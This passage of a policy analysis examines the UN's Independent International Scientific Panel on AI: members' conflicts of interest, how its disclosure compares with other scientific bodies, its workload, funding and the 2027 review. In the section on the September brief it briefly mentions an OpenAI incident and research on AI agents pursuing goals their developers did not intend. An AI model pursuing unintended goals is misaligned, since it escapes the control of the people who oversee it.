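Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and the founder of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, according to the panel's *Panel Members* page. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines his roles in Britain. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition, citing Bengio's position as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. He also joined the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a LawZero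 project he leads. Kahl argues that each role may follow its own rules while nobody is shown to check how the roles fit together. Britain is not one of the panel's listed donors, so these connections are not evidence about the panel's funding, but they do show how hard it is to find a leading AI scientist without such connections.

A panel member with a conflict of interest is arguably a greater risk than a donor with the same conflict, because the member helps write the report. But excluding everyone with industry experience would be a poor solution, since the companies that build the most advanced systems hold much of the knowledge about them. The usual compromise is to let such people serve, publish their interests and keep them out of decisions that affect their employers. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to do this through a standing conflict-of-interest committee, with rules on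 when a member must step aside.

### Disclosure at other scientific bodies

The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but the Preliminary Report includes no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare the practice of three older bodies, which differ considerably in how much they make public.

| Body | How it handles members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU | Publishes each member's disclosure form in a searchable database |
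| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Keeps individual disclosures confidential; a standing committee reviews them |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Requires members to disclose; published no individual declarations with its first report |

The panel is no more secretive than the IPCC in what it publishes, but the IPCC has a known committee that reads the forms. Tucker and colleagues recommend the European agency's approach because the panel warns about concentrated power. There is also a practical argument for it. A medicines committee judges products from many firms, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so one undeclared link could be relevant to a large part of what the panel assesses.

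These practices all concern members, so the panel would need a separate rule for donors. Even under the strictest practice, the public would learn about a member's job at Google but not the size of Germany's gift or the terms of Omidyar's.

Oweke explains that at the IPCC and at IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy. The AI panel, by contrast, can adopt strict rules without waiting for governments to agree, but its members also decide how much they must disclose about themselves. When the panel was appointed, Britain said trust in its independence was essential for its reports to be widely used, so members have a good reason to be more open than they are required to be.

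The three governments and the Omidyar Network could publish how much they gave without waiting for the panel's rules. ODET could too, since the staff who raise the money presumably know what each donor gave and on what terms.

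## Whether thin resources limit the panel's work

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its Preliminary Report on 1 July. Its unpaid members wrote the 58-page report, which has 386 references, in more than 60 virtual meetings and one three-day meeting in person. More funding might have improved the report, depending on what the members lacked.

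### The weekly load

Yoshua Bengio and his co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, described the panel's work to the General Assembly on 19 June. The panel may brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The United Nations' record of this briefing, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), is an automatic transcript that garbles several names, so its wording may be slightly off.

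The members split into seven working groups, which covered:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and chose where to work, and anyone could read another group's drafts or join its meetings. Most had two or three meetings a week, one with their own group, one with the full panel and, for some, one with an editorial group. With seven group meetings and one full-panel meeting a week, the panel would reach 60 meetings in about eight weeks, so it probably kept to the full schedule for only about half of the period from March to July. Ressa said the panel had roughly a month to argue everything out.

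Panel members had reading and writing to do in addition to attending meetings. Ressa told the Assembly that every member had spent far more time on the panel than they had expected.

### The meeting in Madrid

The three-day meeting opened on 22 April in the lower house of the Spanish parliament, according to the Spanish prime minister's office (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence*, 2026). The panel had been working for seven weeks and had ten left.

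According to Bengio, the Madrid meeting enabled members to settle the report's structure and scope and to create the editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group. The group then met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions and do tasks that nobody else had taken on. Bengio told states that more in-person meetings would be vital and asked them to keep funding such meetings.

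Bengio's account of the in-person meeting is specific, and 40 people who barely knew each other plausibly agreed on an outline faster in one room. He is also asking for more money, which gives him a reason to praise the meeting. But the panel met in person only once, and the editorial group did its later work in weekly meetings. This supports funding one in-person meeting early in the work on each report more than it supports funding a regular series.

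Relying on a host government can also associate the panel with that government's politics. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez opened the meeting with a speech calling for AI "governed by common rules for all", a policy demand that the panel itself is not allowed to make. There is no sign that the speech changed the report, but a panel that could pay for its own meetings would not need to open one with a politician's speech.

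### What states asked for and what they offered

More than 30 delegations spoke at the June briefing, and none pledged money or responded to Bengio's appeal. Germany, Japan and Spain, the panel's three government donors, did not speak individually, although the European Union spoke for its members. Indonesia and Kenya said they were ready to contribute but did not say how.

Many delegations asked the panel to do more. The EU suggested nine thematic briefs, on subjects including education, labour markets and malicious use of AI. The United Arab Emirates asked whether the report covered disability, humanitarian work and data centres' water and energy use. The Philippines recommended regular exchanges with member states.

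Several requests concerned developing countries. Indonesia urged the panel to involve researchers from the Global South and add regional case studies, and Uganda asked how the panel would use African datasets and expertise. Nobody connected these requests to travel support, the one use of donations that the Assembly singled out in the founding resolution. The Group of 77 called for affordable and sustainable financing for AI in developing countries, but not for the panel.

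Britain came closest to asking about support staff when it asked how panellists and non-panellists had shared the drafting. The co-chairs didn't answer that part of its question. Earlier in the meeting, Ressa had said that support staff have clear and limited roles and that the panel strictly limits who can see its documents and attend its meetings.

The lack of pledges is only weak evidence that states won't pay, because delegates had three minutes each and governments may prefer to arrange contributions privately. Still, the states that spoke gave the panel more tasks without offering more resources.

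### Time, hours, staff and cash

Bengio said the first report was preliminary because the panel lacked time. He said it was clear from the beginning that a panel appointed in February could not produce a comprehensive report by early July. Extra money would not have moved the deadline, because the Assembly had tied the first Global Dialogue to an ITU summit in Geneva.

The panel had no members for more than half of the ten months between the resolution and the report. The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and staff then had to review them. A larger team might have finished sooner, so thin staffing may have left the panel less time to write. But the Secretary-General also needed time to choose candidates and the Assembly to vote on them, and a larger team would not have shortened either step.

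The time members can give is harder to increase. Ressa said collective drafting is slow because any member can challenge the wording or add evidence. At the end, each member also read the whole text and could register a dissent, though nobody did. A donor could pay a university to release a member from teaching, but that would create a new link between the donor and the member.

Unpaid work can also give some members more influence than others. Volunteers led the working groups and filled the editorial group. Bengio stressed that the leaders had no extra say and that any member could attend the editorial meetings, but a professor with a heavy teaching load and no assistant will probably miss more of those meetings than a colleague at a rich institute. If so, members' lack of time also works against the regional balance the Assembly wanted.

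The volunteer leaders kept their groups on schedule and made sure drafts circulated, which may be a sign of a staff shortage, since a secretariat could do that work. But the panel had nine rapporteurs for seven groups, so it may have preferred to keep the job among its members. Extra drafting staff would save members the most time, but a text written largely by UN staff would be less clearly the panel's own, which would make Britain's question more pressing. The panel could more safely use extra staff to search the literature, check references and arrange meetings.

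Money matters for a narrower set of tasks, mainly meeting in person and consulting outsiders. In June, Bengio described a mechanism for consulting outside experts only as a possibility. Video calls would make much of this work cheap, but interpretation, translation and workshops in places with poor internet connections would still be costly.

Some gaps in the report have little to do with the panel's resources. The members named seven areas where they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs, its environmental cost and whether existing governance instruments work. Bengio told states that they would not find all the evidence they wanted because some of it does not exist yet. The Assembly asked the panel to synthesise existing research, so commissioning the missing studies would stretch its mandate even if it had the money.

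The deadline limited the first report most, followed by the time panel members could give it. The claim that money was the main limit is therefore weak.

### What the September brief adds

The panel's first thematic brief is evidence that it can work quickly with its current resources. The OpenAI incident took place in the summer of 2026, and the panel published its assessment on 21 September. The brief compared the incident with wider research on AI agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and reviewed safety practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

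The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the Assembly's annual meeting, according to the United Nations press release. The panel may only have wanted to reach that audience in time. The label also suggests that the scientific work was ready before the editing, which staff do.

A brief on one incident is a much smaller task than an annual report, and the subject is close to Bengio's research on AI safety. Oweke also notes that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. In July the panel named seven possible subjects for briefs: the environment, child safety, governance instruments, space, quantum technology, legal systems and financial markets. Its first two briefs, on the OpenAI incident and building AI capacity, covered none of them. The panel was right to respond to a major incident, but each unplanned brief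 takes up hours of the same 40 people's time.

### What the 2027 report will demand

The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and CADE expects it to inform the second Global Dialogue. The Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The members therefore have about ten months after the Preliminary Report to write the comprehensive one, a little over twice as long as they had for the first.

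The panel also has more to do. It described the Preliminary Report as a basis for wider consultation with external experts, and somebody has to read, sort and answer the comments that consultation produces. Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methodology. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish meeting summaries and its responses to expert feedback, and to set out competing views where members disagree. These are reasonable requests for a scientific body, but nearly all create work for staff as well as members. A staff shortage that the panel could work around in 2026 may therefore matter more in 2027.

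The UN General Assembly requires only an annual report from the panel and leaves thematic briefs to the panel's judgement, so members can postpone the briefs if they run short of time.

### Other scientific bodies

The panel has not published how much its donors contribute or how many hours its loaned staff work, so outsiders cannot compare its real budget with those of similar bodies. Schedules and review rules are easier to compare, and the table includes those of the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES and the *International AI Safety Report*.

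| Body | Report cycle | Who oversees or commissions it | Review and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Six to seven years | A plenary of all member states | Governments review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers |
| IPBES | Three years | A plenary of all member states | Governments review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Interim version in May 2024, first full report in January 2025, new edition in 2026 | Commissioned by the British government | An international expert panel advises the chair |
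| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | One year | Created by the General Assembly; writes its own rules of procedure | No UN review or approval of findings |

How long the climate and biodiversity bodies take is a poor indication of how long the AI panel needs. Oweke explains that their long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, and that approval has become harder at the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised. The AI panel avoids the government part of this process, which saves years. But it loses governments as critical readers and has not yet replaced them with regular outside review.

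The *International AI Safety Report* is a closer match. Governments announced it at a summit in November 2023. The interim version came out six months after the announcement, and the full report came out after 14 months. The AI panel published its preliminary report less than five months after its appointment and should present its full report just under 15 months after it. The similar timetable suggests a full report by May 2027 is feasible.

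The comparison with the Safety Report fails because the panel must cover farming, schools, culture and jobs as well as the safety of advanced AI, which is the report's subject. The panel also has to keep asking for support, whereas a government backed the Safety Report from the start.

The panel has already benefited from that British investment. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. This was a sensible way to save time, but it may have affected the balance of the Preliminary Report. A panel with little time can write more about subjects that others have already reviewed, which could partly explain the focus on frontier AI and catastrophic risk that Tucker and colleagues criticised. If so, more help with literature searches on the neglected subjects would improve the balance more than another in-person meeting.

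### The 2027 review

Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the Assembly "may" consider and decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation dates that review to September 2027, four months after the panel is due to present its first full report. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Governments could therefore change or end the panel's terms of reference with about 17 months of the current appointments left.

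The word "may" also allows the Assembly to do nothing. The panel's present terms would then presumably continue, since the resolution sets no expiry date for it. But a donor deciding in early 2027 can't be sure they will, and will find it safer to pay for one meeting or one report than to promise several years of support. A UN agency has a similar reason to lend an employee for a few months rather than create a lasting post. Short commitments would leave the panel raising money while it works on each report, and would give it a reason to avoid upsetting governments just before the review.

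The Assembly could also use the review to make the panel's funding more secure, either by removing the phrase "within existing resources" or by approving a few permanent staff. The case for either change will be easier to judge once the full report is out. The Assembly could approve money sooner through the ordinary budget process, but the UN is already cutting posts for lack of cash. If states wait for the review, any new money would probably arrive in 2028, the last full year of the current members' terms.
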